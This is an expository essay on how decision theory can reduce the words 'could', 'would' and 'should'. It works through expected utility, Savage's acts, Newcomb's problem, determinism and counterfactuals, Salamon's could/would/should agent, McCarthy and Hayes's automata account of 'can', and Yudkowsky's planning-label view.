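# Reducing "could", "would" and "should" in decision theory

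## The parts of a decision problem and where the three words enter

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The agent is usually a person but can be anything that deliberates and acts. Economists use the theory to explain why people buy insurance, and programmers use it to build machines that plan. Its central rule is that, of the actions an agent could take, it should take the one that would turn out best. The rule is easy to understand for most people, but it is harder to say what "could" and "would" mean for an action that the agent is never going to take.

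### An umbrella and a 30% chance of rain

To set up a decision problem, a theorist lists the options, meaning the actions the agent could take. The theorist also lists the states the world might be in and gives each state a probability. Each option in each state has one outcome, and the theorist assigns each outcome a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is by the standard the agent acts on. That standard need not be selfish or based on money or pleasure.

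The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the case of someone who is about to go for a long walk and wonders whether to bring an umbrella. With its utilities and a 30% chance of rain, the problem looks like this:

| | Rain (30%) | No rain (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 |

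The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, with each state counting in proportion to its probability. Taking the umbrella gives 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 5. Leaving it gives 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the walker should leave it at home. At a 60% chance of rain, the figure in the encyclopedia's own version, leaving it drops to 4 and she should take it. The two options tie at 50%. In general, for an option *a*,

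EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × u(*o*(*a*, *s*)),

where the sum runs over the states *s*, P(*s*) is the probability of a state, and *o*(*a*, *s*) is the outcome of *a* in that state.

The utilities do more than rank the outcomes. If the walker's utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, she would rank the three outcomes the same way, but at a 60% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Doubling every utility, or adding 100 to each, doesn't change which choice is better.

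"Could" enters with the rows. Stopping the rain and leaving the umbrella would score a perfect 10, but the table has no row for it because the walker cannot stop the rain. "Would" enters with the cells: if she left the umbrella and it rained, she would get wet. "Should" enters last, when we calculate which row to choose. This word has more than one use, because the rule can be a guide for someone deliberating or a standard for judging what someone did, as Thoma's *Decision Theory* distinguishes. A walker who leaves her umbrella at home out of habit, on a day with a 30% chance of rain, meets the standard without having calculated anything.

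This arithmetic requires a complete table, and the usual definitions don't help much in completing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes acts as "in some sense, things that she can do", and Thoma refers to actions that are "open to the agent". "Can" and "open to" are close synonyms of "could". The definition of a state relies on the same idea, since states are the things outside the decision-maker's control. These definitions are adequate for a reader who can already recognize an option, but they wouldn't help someone write a program that lists the options.

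### Savage's acts

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its best-known form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Savage starts with only states and outcomes, and defines an act as a function from states to outcomes. Leaving the umbrella is the function that takes "rain" to "wet" and "no rain" to "dry and unencumbered". Savage's reason was that a decision-maker has no cause to distinguish between acts that have the same consequences in every state.

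Suppose an agent has preferences over all such functions, and that these preferences obey certain axioms (for instance, if she likes *g* at least as much as *f*, and *h* at least as much as *g*, then she likes *h* at least as much as *f*). Savage proved that she can then be represented as preferring whatever has the higher expected utility, using exactly one assignment of probabilities to states and a utility scale that is unique apart from its zero and its unit. We can therefore infer both what she believes and how much she wants things from her preferences alone.

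"All such functions" includes acts the agent cannot perform. Two states and three outcomes make nine functions, and the walker can perform only two of them. One of the other seven leaves her dry and unencumbered whatever the weather, with an expected utility of 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the opposite example, a stroll that is wet and miserable in both rain and sunshine, and remarks that it matches nothing an agent could even in principle choose to do. The theorem can include such acts because the agent only has to rank them in imagination. But nothing in the functions themselves distinguishes the two real options from the other seven, so whoever uses the framework has to supply the list of options.

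"Would" gets similar treatment. Once an act is a function, it is true by definition that the walker would get wet if she left her umbrella and it rained, because that outcome is part of what the act is. Shaffer (2008), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, objects that this skips the part of the problem that the agent most needs to know about. In an example of Savage's, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be bad. According to the table, breaking a bad egg into the bowl ruins the other five. Shaffer argues that the bare definition would equally allow cracking the egg to turn the eggs to gold. To fill in the table, the cook needs beliefs of the form "if I broke this egg into the bowl and it were bad, the omelet would be lost", which are beliefs about how causes work in her kitchen.

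A defender of Savage can reply that he meant a state to describe everything that might matter to the agent. A state could then include the fact that bad eggs spoil good ones, so that state and act together do settle the outcome. This works formally, but it moves the "would" from the cell into the description of the state, where it is no better explained. In some cases there may also be no such fact to include. Suppose someone refuses a bet on a coin, so nobody tosses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the view that no particular outcome would have resulted from a toss, though either heads or tails might have. Several philosophers have therefore proposed putting a probability in the cell where Savage put a single outcome.

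The philosopher Richard Jeffrey instead treated the outcome as, in effect, the act and the state together, such as "she leaves the umbrella and it rains". The act and the state then determine what goes in each cell, but we still need to know how probable each state is if she acts one way or the other. This hardly matters for the umbrella, since carrying one has no bearing on the weather, but in other problems the decision depends on it.

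### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands before two boxes. The open one contains $1,000, and the closed one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor who has been right in 99% of similar cases put the million in the closed box if and only if the prediction was that the agent would take only that box. The predictor has since left, and the closed box is already full or empty.

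| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Everyone agrees on the payoffs in the cells. In each column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. But agents who take only the closed box nearly always find the million there, and agents who take both nearly always find the closed box empty. People disagree about which of these facts bears on what would happen if the agent took one box or both.

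Evidential decision theory is the rule to take the action that would be the best news about outcomes. Causal decision theory is the rule to take the action that would cause the best expected outcome. The two rules give different answers to Newcomb's problem because the agent's choice is strong evidence about what is in the closed box but has no effect on it. Both rules contain the word "would", but their supporters mean different things by it.

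### Determinism and the actions not taken

A predictor with that record must be working from something that exists before the agent chooses. Determinism is the extreme form of this idea: the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes this thesis from fatalism and predictability, which people often confuse with it. Fatalism is the view that certain things will happen whatever anyone does, for instance because the gods will it. Under determinism, what people do still matters to what happens, since their deliberations are among the events that lead to the result. A deterministic world could also be unpredictable to every predictor inside it, because tiny initial differences grow into large ones and because no such predictor could have enough computing power.

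The puzzle for decision theory does not depend on the unsettled question of whether determinism is true, because a deterministic computer program that chooses between options also raises it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe such a case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action, so which other actions "could" it have taken? And how should anyone describe the world in which it takes one of them, given that a deterministic part of the environment would then do something it does not actually do? Soares and Fallenstein set the first question aside, noting that it might be hard, and concentrated on the second. They held that answering it requires a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals (statements of what would be the case if something false were true), and that no such theory yet existed.

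The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires that no state rule out any act, and it defines states as things outside the decision-maker's control that influence the outcome. Yesterday's arrangement of all the particles in the world, including those in the walker's head, is outside her control today and influences the outcome, so by that definition it belongs among the columns of the umbrella table. But if determinism holds, each such column is compatible with only one row once the laws of nature are added, and half the cells describe things that cannot happen. The definition and the requirement are still consistent, because the requirement is only for *logical* independence and the laws of nature are not truths of logic. In practice, people avoid the problem by using coarse columns, such as "rain" and "no rain", that don't specify the state of the walker's brain.

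Coarse columns make the table usable, but they don't settle what the unused row means. Suppose the walker is in fact going to leave her umbrella at home. To imagine her taking it, we have to suppose either that the past was different or that a law of nature failed somewhere. A different past might come with different weather. Perhaps she would have taken the umbrella only after a worse forecast, in which case rain was also more likely. The cell's entry, "dry but encumbered", doesn't specify which change to make.

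### What a reduction is

One way to answer such questions is to reduce the words. A reduction of a word is an account of it that does not use the word or its synonyms and is exact enough to compute with. Physics has a famous case. In a dilute gas, the temperature *T*, counted from absolute zero, and the mean kinetic energy with which the molecules fly about obey the equation

mean kinetic energy = (3/2) *kT*,

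where *k* is a constant of about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Given the masses and speeds of the molecules, someone with no notion of hot or cold could compute the temperature. At room temperature the mean energy comes to about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. Even this example has its limits, since outside such simple cases physicists need a more general definition of temperature. Within those limits the word "hot" has disappeared from the explanation.

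Reducing a word differs from declaring it meaningless, because a reduced word stays in use. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which supposedly escaped from whatever burned. Later chemists concluded that phlogiston didn't exist and dropped the word. The word "temperature" survived the kinetic theory. Soup was as hot as before and thermometers still worked, but physicists could now say what thermometers had been measuring.

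"Should" can guide an agent only if there is more than one option she "could" take. Someone might discard "could" as an empty word, as chemists discarded phlogiston, because under determinism only one thing was ever going to happen and nobody could have done anything else. But the decision table would then have only one row, for the option the agent will in fact take, and that option would count as the best one whatever it was.

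A reduction has to preserve the distinctions people already draw with the word. Suppose the state of the world at breakfast fixes both that the walker will leave her umbrella at home and that the day will stay dry. In the ordinary sense, she still could have taken the umbrella, but she could not have made it rain. A reduction of "could" must start from a description of the walker and her surroundings that does not use "can" or "able", and its list of available actions must include taking the umbrella but not making it rain. A reduction of "would" must start from the same description and an action she does not take, picking up the umbrella, and return the outcome "dry but encumbered".

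## The argument that the words need reducing

In 2009 Anna Salamon, a researcher interested in how to build artificial intelligence, imagined designing a machine named Bob to go out into the world and earn as much utility as it can for its builder. She asked whether Bob should have a model of the world that includes many actions it "could" take, each with results that "would" follow. Many things change the world without such a model. A river carves a valley and a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and neither compares alternatives. Most people assume that Bob should compare them, but Salamon argued that nobody could yet explain why, or say exactly what Bob should calculate.

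### An algorithm with three labels

Salamon defined a could/would/should agent as any algorithm that has the following parts:

- a list of actions *a*₁, *a*₂, ..., *a*ₙ, which carry the label "could";
- a number U(*a*ᵢ) for each action on the list, its expected payoff, which carries the label "would";
- a rule that searches the numbers and makes the agent take the action with the highest one, which is what the agent "should" do.

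The umbrella problem fits this definition, where the numbers are the expected utilities at a 30% chance of rain. But the definition doesn't restrict where the list or the numbers come from, so the program in the right-hand column below fits it equally well.

| Listed action | Calculated numbers | Made-up numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 2 |
| Leave the umbrella | 7 | 1 |
| Stand on the doormat and hum | not listed | 40 |
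| Stop the rain | not listed | −3 |

With the made-up numbers, the walker hums on her doormat all afternoon. Even "stop the rain" can stay on the list, because the definition only requires the agent to carry out the highest-scoring action, and an action scored −3 will never be the highest.

We can build a could/would/should agent that behaves in any way we like. If we give a foolish action the number 1 and every other action 0, the agent will take the foolish action. So if all we know about a machine is that it has this form, we know nothing about how well it will do.

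### Four puzzle pieces

Yet many agents that do well seem to have this form. Salamon laid out the difficulty in four "puzzle pieces", which work as the premises of her argument:

1. Could/would/should agents are common. People, some other animals, game-playing programs and scheduling software all have roughly this structure, which suggests that it is good for something.
2. The usual explanation of why it is good is wrong. According to that explanation, the agent stands at a point where physics leaves the matter open, faces several real options, and gets the best of them by thinking hard. But each of these agents is a deterministic physical system. It goes through a single sequence of movements, and we describe some of those movements as "examining alternatives".
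3. Agents that do well presumably don't use made-up numbers. Their "woulds" have some useful property, but it isn't clear what the property is or how to write an algorithm that produces numbers with it.
4. Every "would" but one concerns something that will not happen. If the agent is going to take *a*₁, then in calculating U(*a*₂) it is asking what would follow from an event that the laws of nature and the state of the world rule out.

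She also proposed that the problem is solved once we understand the concepts well enough to build circuits that compute them and to name the good results that an agent without them would miss. Until then, someone who models Bob on human deliberation may copy the labels but lose whatever made them useful.

A reader of Salamon's draft asked what other kinds of agent there could be. She compared this attitude to that of beginners in mathematics who want to add fractions by adding the numerators and the denominators, which gives 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, less than 1/2. When a teacher objects, they demand to know why it doesn't work, as if a nice-sounding procedure were correct until someone refuted it. Silas Barta, a commenter on her essay, complained that this amounted to telling him he would understand when he was older. He had a point, since the analogy doesn't describe any other kind of agent. Her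 example of the made-up numbers supports her case better, because it shows that an agent can go through the steps of deliberation and gain nothing from it.

### How common such agents are

Several commenters doubted that people work this way. In a fast reaction, the brain has no time to represent several responses and compare them. In some experiments, researchers can predict what a subject will choose, and the subject then gives a plausible reason that seems to have played no part in the choice. If people are wrong about how they think, the programs they write may contain the same mistake. One commenter suspected that the field went wrong because chess players can describe their search through possible moves in words, and early researchers took that as a model of thought. Another pointed out that if deliberation evolved only once, then people, other animals and the programs that people write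 count as only one example.

These objections weaken the claim that such agents are common, but Salamon's puzzle would remain even if only one existed. Whether or not the brain works this way, a conventional chess program lists moves, scores each one, plays the move with the highest score and beats nearly everyone. Its programmers know it works this way because they wrote the code.

### A planet that wants to be a whale

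Barta also had the opposite worry, that everything might count as a could/would/should agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that one could in principle work out the laws of physics from a single pebble, and those laws cover what the pebble would do in all sorts of circumstances. Barta therefore argued that we can describe the pebble as an agent that assigns a value of zero to every motion except the one that follows those laws, and then makes that motion. In the same way, a planet "could" go elsewhere if the bodies around it had different masses, and "should" follow its orbit. If that is right, the definition excludes nothing, and there is no other way to build Bob.

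Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that we cannot tell what a planet wants from where it goes, since it might want to be a whale and be unable to become one. Barta answered that turning into a whale would not minimize the planet's free energy, a quantity that tends to fall in many physical processes. Nesov doubted that free energy applies to orbits, but his main objection was that physicists can usually describe a system's motion as minimizing or maximizing any of several quantities. Calling one of them the planet's preference is as arbitrary as saying that it wants to be a whale. The same physics applies to the walker's body, and we can't learn from it whether she minds getting wet.

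Other commenters proposed testing for physical representations of the alternatives. An engineer can find the moves and scores in a chess computer's memory, then change a score and watch the computer play a different move. Nobody has found anything similar in a pebble, whose list of alternatives exists only in Barta's description. Barta had argued elsewhere that a rock is not a general-purpose computer, because anyone who interprets it as performing a long computation has to supply that computation in the interpretation. That argument seems to count against the pebble too.

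The test handles pebbles and chess computers, but it is not yet exact. Nesov, who did not defend Salamon's category, doubted that anyone could say precisely why human "meat" runs such an algorithm and a tree does not. The exchange does show that behavior alone can't identify these agents, since an observer can always assign 1 to whatever a thing did and 0 to everything else. A reduction of "could" therefore has to refer to what goes on inside the agent.

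### The options on a chessboard

Chess seems to provide the real options that Salamon said physics does not. White has 20 legal first moves, and the rules determine the position that results from each. One commenter concluded that "if I make this move" is perfectly clear in chess. The player works out the new position from the rules and assumes the opponent will make the best reply.

Another agreed that chess programs have real choices in some sense, but said that the whole task was to specify that sense and explain why it is useful. A program that starts from the same position with the same settings will make the same move each time. Suppose it is going to advance its king's pawn, and suppose someone proves this from its code. If we now add the assumption that it advances its queen's pawn instead, we have a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything at all follows from a contradiction:

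- The program advances its king's pawn. So either it advances its king's pawn or its opponent resigns.
- But by our assumption it does not advance its king's pawn. So its opponent resigns.

Chess players never draw this conclusion because they leave the program's code out of the calculation. They keep the position and the rules, and ignore every fact about which move the program is going to make. (Logicians have also devised systems, known as relevant logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. These block the absurd conclusion, but someone still has to decide which facts to keep.)

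Within the game, both words can be reduced to the rules. A player "could" make any move the rules permit, and the position that "would" result is the one the rules give. This works because someone wrote the rules and everyone agrees to consider nothing else. An animal looking for food in a forest has no such rules. It might lie low, switch to smaller prey or head toward the sun, but something has to select those few options from a continuous range of movements, and something has to determine which facts stay fixed while the animal considers each one.

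### What makes the numbers useful

One commenter thought the mystery would disappear in a simple enough example. Suppose a machine can enter −1, 0 or 10 into a function F and must choose the input that gives the largest result. If F(*x*) = *x*², the results are 1, 0 and 100, so it enters 10. It considered −1 without entering it, and nothing paradoxical happened. In real life the machine can't run F before acting, so it must use a model of F. On this account, its "woulds" are useful because the model matches F.

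This seems right for umbrellas, but it assumes that there is an F to match. Squaring has a result for −1 because mathematicians defined it for every number. The world gives an agent one result, for the one action it takes. Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is never wrong, and an agent who takes only the closed box and finds the million. Here are two candidates for F:

| | Takes only the closed box | Takes both boxes |
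|---|---|---|
| F₁: the prediction would have matched her choice | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| F₂: the closed box would have held what it in fact holds | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Both functions agree with everything that happened. They differ only in the value they assign to the action she didn't take, and whether she chose well depends on that value. Salamon traced the dispute over Newcomb's problem to this choice between "woulds", and later drew three causal models of the problem to separate the possibilities.

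An agent can also do well without such numbers. A look-up table gives an action for each situation and contains no alternatives or payoffs. The walker's table needs only two lines: if the chance of rain is above 50%, take the umbrella; otherwise, leave it. Whatever the forecast, she will do as well with this table as she would by calculating expected utilities. One programmer remarked that he writes nearly all his code as a series of "if this, then do that". So an agent doesn't need "could", "would" and "should" to act well.

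Often whoever made the table used "could", "would" and "should" in making it. Programmers have built tables that give perfect chess moves when seven or fewer pieces remain on the board, by working backward from finished games through the legal moves. But natural selection also produces creatures with good instincts, without comparing anything beforehand, because the creatures with worse instincts die out.

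Salamon thought limits on computation were part of the answer. Suppose a machine's wiring affects the world only through its policy, the rule that gives its action for every observation it might make. The designer can then install any computation she likes without penalty, including the one she would use herself to work out what the machine should do. With unlimited time, she could work out the best policy in advance and store it as a table. But chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, far too many to store. A machine that compares moves as it plays can concentrate its computation on the current position.

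This explains when deliberating during the game is better than deliberating before it. Salamon added that the form might stop being useful if the machine's inner workings had large effects of their own, for instance if the heat from its computing mattered as much as its actions. She also acknowledged that the explanation depends on the designer's own idea of what the machine should do, which leads to a regress of designers.

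### Actions that will never happen

Her claim that nearly every "would" concerns an impossible event has an exact version in Gallow's *Counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*. Suppose determinism is true and you chose *a*. It is tempting to say all of the following about what would have been the case if you had not chosen *a*:

- no miracle would have occurred, meaning that no law of nature would have failed;
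- the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same;
- something that is in fact true would have been false.

Under determinism, the beginning and the laws together guarantee every true statement. So if the first two claims are right, and if whatever they jointly guarantee would also have been the case, then every true statement would still have been true, including the statement that you chose *a*, which contradicts the third claim. Anyone who wants to say what would have happened has to give up one of the claims or the principle that connects them.

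The most popular reply to Salamon was that the agent isn't in this position. While it deliberates, it doesn't yet know what it will do, so for the agent none of its options is contrary to fact. One commenter wrote that there can be no counterfactual until there is a fact for it to be counter to. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a later view of this kind, "counterfactual nonrealism", which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, only the agent's uncertainty about which action it is taking.

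The reply explains how an agent can consider *a*₂ without contradicting itself, at least if it can't tell what it will do, but it doesn't explain how to calculate U(*a*₂). The doormat program also doesn't know what it will do until it has compared its numbers, and not knowing doesn't make those numbers any better. An agent in Newcomb's problem may be undecided and still need to know whether to use F₁ or F₂.

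Another commenter suggested making every option possible by having Bob occasionally use quantum dice to pick an action at random. With two options and a 2% chance of acting at random, he randomly takes each option 1% of the time, and U(*a*₂) can describe the occasions when he randomly takes *a*₂. This would work in many situations. But when a predictor is involved, the results of a random choice may be a poor guide to the results of a deliberate one, because the predictor might be able to foresee Bob's reasoning but not the dice.

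### Predicting without counterfactuals

If counterfactuals are this troublesome, an agent might try to do without them. Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson (2011) proved in *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals* that it can do so when making predictions. They described a reasoner who knows the history so far and wants to predict what comes next. She has a set of weighted hypotheses, each of which rules out some possible histories. To predict, she discards the hypotheses that actual history has refuted and, for each outcome, adds up the weights of the remaining hypotheses that imply it. To say what would have happened on another path, she uses the surviving hypotheses that also apply to that path.

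The method gives sensible answers to everyday questions. "What would have happened if she had put her hand in the fire?" has a clear answer because many well-tested hypotheses apply to hands and fires. The method gives no clear answer to "What would have happened if there were no gravity?" because nobody has ever tested a hypothesis about such a world.

Now suppose the reasoner is certain of some counterfactual and adds it to her records as though she had observed it. Di Tillio and colleagues proved that none of her predictions will change. Say the walker left her umbrella at home yesterday, and has the following hypotheses about umbrellas and about today's weather:

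| Hypothesis | Weight |
|---|---|
| Umbrellas keep people dry, and it will rain today | 3 |
| Umbrellas keep people dry, and it won't rain today | 2 |
| Umbrellas leak, and it will rain today | 0 |

She is certain that she would have stayed dry yesterday with the umbrella, because every hypothesis with any weight implies it. If she records this as an observation, she has to discard the hypothesis that umbrellas leak. But that hypothesis already had no weight, so the odds still favor rain by 3 to 2. The general proof is the same, because a counterfactual can eliminate only hypotheses that conflict with it, and if any of those had weight, she wouldn't have been certain of it.

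The result applies to a logically omniscient reasoner, who has thought of every hypothesis and sees all its consequences, and it concerns paths that were possible in the past but weren't taken. The economists recognized that making a decision is different. Before a pedestrian decides whether to step in front of a car, she needs to know that she will be hit if she does. Erasing yesterday's counterfactual from the walker's records leaves her forecast unchanged, but erasing U(*a*₂) from her decision may change what she does. So the theorem gives no reason to think that an agent can choose without "would". Di Tillio and colleagues suggested that counterfactuals may also help real people predict, since working through a path not taken can bring to mind a hypothesis they had overlooked. This fits Salamon's idea that the words are useful because computation is limited.

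Their method computes a "would" from hypotheses and weights, so it might look like the reduction she wanted, but it takes the weights as given. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, no agent ever makes both choices at once, so no record of past agents could refute either "the prediction would have matched any choice" or "the contents would have been the same whatever she chose". The method's answer therefore depends entirely on how much weight each hypothesis started with.

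### Leaving the words undefined

One might also deny that a theory has to define these words, since every chain of definitions must stop somewhere. Euclid's definition of a point, "that which has no part", doesn't help anyone find one. Modern geometers leave "point" and "line" undefined and state axioms about them, such as that exactly one line passes through any two points. David Hilbert, who put geometry into this form, remarked that one might as well speak of chairs, tables and beer mugs instead of points, lines and planes. Savage treated acts in much the same way, and this doesn't weaken his theorem.

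This is a good defense for proving theorems. Geometry can leave its words undefined because its axioms tightly constrain what the words can mean. If we read "point" as "chair" and "line" as "table", the axioms will usually be false. The definition of a could/would/should agent puts almost no constraint on "could" and "would", so the doormat program satisfies it. Whoever applies geometry also has to supply an interpretation of its words. A surveyor can treat a beam of light as a line because she already knows how to produce a beam, but a person building Bob has no independent way to produce a correct "would".

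Leaving "would" undefined also leaves the advice in Newcomb's problem undefined, and choosing a side doesn't fix this. *Why would you do that?* is by a supporter of causal decision theory who thinks taking both boxes is clearly right and is unimpressed by the alleged counterexamples. The author's one worry is what exactly the theory should say. Loosely, the agent compares how good the world would be if she chose A with how good it would be if she chose B, but the author is unsure how to make that comparison precise.

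## "Could" as ability: what the agent would achieve if it chose to

### Cutting the wires

In 2009, Salamon asked for an account of these words exact enough to build into a circuit. McCarthy and Hayes had proposed an account of "can" forty years earlier, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a program that decides what to do by working out the results of the actions it can take. The program also had to show that it has these alternatives without denying that it is a deterministic machine, so they needed a precise meaning for "can".

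McCarthy and Hayes described the world as a system of automata, simple machines that send signals to one another. At each tick of a clock, an automaton's present state and incoming signals determine its next state. One automaton might represent a person and another the room she is in. To find out what an automaton can do, we disconnect its outputs from the rest of the system and let an outsider send signals in its place. The automaton can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would eventually lead to it. How the automaton picks its own signals doesn't affect what it can do.

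Their example has three automata. Each state is a number, and all three start at 0.

- Automaton 1 adds 1 to its state at every tick. It sends automaton 2 the number 2 while its own state is 0, and the number 1 from then on.
- Automaton 2 adds to its state whatever automaton 1 sends, plus twice whatever automaton 3 sends.
- Automaton 3, having started at 0, stays there and sends 0.

| Time | State of automaton 1 | Signal from 1 to 2 | State of automaton 2 | State of automaton 3 |
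|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Without interference, automaton 2 jumps from 0 to 2 and then counts upward, so it is never in state 1. If we disconnect automaton 1 and the outsider sends a 1 at time 0 instead of a 2, automaton 2 moves to 0 + 1 + 2 × 0 = 1. So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, although it never will.

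Next, we reconnect automaton 1 and disconnect automaton 3. If the outsider sends a number *x* in place of automaton 3's signal, automaton 2 moves to 0 + 2 + 2*x*. No signal in this system is negative, so the result is at least 2 and the state never falls afterwards. Automaton 3 therefore cannot put automaton 2 in state 1.

Nothing in the system is random, but there is still a fact about what automaton 1 can do but won't. The definition also gives the right answers about the umbrella. If the walker is one automaton and the weather is another, and an outsider controls her movements, some movements put the umbrella in her hand but none makes it rain. McCarthy (2000) later applied the idea to politics. He remarked that East Germany took choices away from its citizens, not the kind of freedom that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics. On his definition, having fewer choices means that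 they could achieve fewer results.

Signals from outside the system complicate the definition of "can". Suppose the weather is such a signal, and the walker's goal is to hold an umbrella exactly when it rains. No fixed sequence of movements achieves this in all weather, but a walker who looks at the sky and responds would succeed. McCarthy and Hayes defined one kind of "can" that requires a single sequence of outputs to work whatever the inputs, and another that lets the outputs depend on the inputs. They did not know which was preferable.

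### Where to cut

Under either definition, what an automaton can do depends on its place in the system, not on its internal structure. This seems wrong for people, since a trained pianist can play pieces that a beginner at the same piano can't. McCarthy and Hayes answered that a person consists of several automata, so the outsider can take over at different points.

| The outsider controls | The person "can" | The person "cannot" |
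|---|---|---|
| the motion of the joints | jump over a building | squeeze through a hole smaller than he is |
| the nerve signals to the muscles | ride a unicycle without having learned | jump over a building |
| the decisions, which the rest of the brain tries to carry out | dial any number someone reads out to him | dial the President's private number, which he doesn't know |

The third cut comes closest to everyday usage, but it requires an "organ of will" that makes decisions and contains no other knowledge. It also doesn't account for the "cannot" in "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings". If we kept narrowing the definition until a person could do only what he actually does, the word would be useless. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that there is no single best notion of "can" and that people use several, sometimes two in one sentence.

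Someone also has to divide the world into automata. McCarthy and Hayes imagined two Martians watching a meeting. One sees several people interacting. The other treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another, so nothing in his scheme corresponds to a single person who can or cannot do something. The first Martian can point out that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and will continue to do so after the meeting ends.

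They added a counting argument but didn't work out the numbers. Few automata split into two parts that exchange only a few different signals, so an automaton that splits in one such way will very rarely split in a second. They inferred that our usual division of the world into people and things almost certainly has a unique and objective status. The argument is suggestive, but it counts all possible automata, and the actual world is not a random sample from them. It also doesn't help us choose whether to draw the agent's boundary at the joints, the nerves or the will, which all lie inside one person.

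### Two stages and greedy John

By the 1969 definition, any part of the world can do things, including automaton 1, which doesn't compare anything. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005) describes two stages that have to happen inside an agent that chooses. The agent first computes its possible actions and their consequences, then decides which consequences it prefers and acts accordingly.

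He wrote the theory in situation calculus, a logical language in which Result(*e*, *s*) is the situation that follows when event *e* happens in situation *s*. For an actor with two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂, the whole theory consists of two sentences:

1. Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*)), *s*)
2. Choose(actor, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if Prefers(actor, Result(*a*₁, *s*), Result(*a*₂, *s*)), and otherwise *a*₂

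The actor does whatever it chooses, and it chooses the first of two actions if it prefers the situation that action would produce. In McCarthy's example, a man called greedy John prefers any situation in which he has more money. The first action would leave him with $2 million and the second with $1 million, so he takes the first.

The function Result gives an outcome for each action without indicating which action John will take, so on its own it describes a future with branches. The two sentences then pick out one branch. A deterministic machine can therefore contain a theory in which several things might happen, and use that theory to choose the one it does. McCarthy thought humans feel free because they can observe the stage at which their choices are laid out. He also stressed that Result(*a*, *s*) is a rough description that the agent works with, not a complete state of the world. Deciding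 what to put in such descriptions is part of the difficulty of building intelligent machines.

By this standard, a tic-tac-toe program that compares moves chooses, while one that plays identically from a stored table doesn't. McCarthy suspected that a frog catching a fly merely reacts. He was doubtful about apes, but proposed an experiment to test them. An ape pushes a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles, each set one of two ways, for 64 possible arrangements, and lands near either the ape or a rival. If an ape trained on 32 arrangements gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, it has probably worked out where the prize would go, because a table learned from the first 32 would have no entries for the rest. However, the ape might have found a shortcut that doesn't require picturing the bounces.

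### A label on a map

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, challenged readers to explain "could" without using "can", "possible", "able" or any synonyms. His own answer starts from the simple planning programs of early artificial intelligence. Such a program takes a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, and looks for a chain of actions from the start to the goal. One method, forward search, keeps a growing collection of states to which the program has found a path and labels each of them "reachable".

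Yudkowsky used the drive from San Jose to Berkeley by way of San Francisco as an example. We can show how the labels work by adding a road from San Jose to Santa Cruz and putting Honolulu on the map with no road to it.

| Step | Town the program examines | Towns it newly labels "reachable" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | San Jose (the start) |
| 1 | San Jose | Santa Cruz, San Francisco |
| 2 | Santa Cruz | none |
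| 3 | San Francisco | Berkeley (the goal) |

The program now has a plan, and the driver goes to Berkeley. Santa Cruz keeps its label even though she never goes there. Honolulu would not get a label no matter how long the search continued.

The basic actions have to count as reachable from the outset, since otherwise the program would have nothing to search. Anything else counts as reachable if it would result from something reachable. For example, if someone can throw a rock, and throwing it would break a window, then she can break the window.

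Yudkowsky claimed that human brains run an instinctive version of this search, that "I could go there" is what the label feels like from the inside, and that people mistake the label for a feature of the world. He asked which arrangement of quarks corresponds to three apples on a table where there *could* be four, and how that arrangement differs from three apples where there could not. He argued that nobody can answer because the difference is in the planner's map, not on the table.

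This explains how two statements that seem to conflict can both be true:

- "I could jump off that cliff."
- "It is physically impossible that I will jump off that cliff."

The first labels the bottom of the cliff as reachable by jumping, which is one of the speaker's basic actions. The second concerns what the whole decision process will produce. If the speaker's brain will never choose to jump, physics rules out the jump, but only by determining the choice. Yudkowsky recommended the fuller wording "I could reach that state by taking this action, if I wanted", which makes the difference easier to see.

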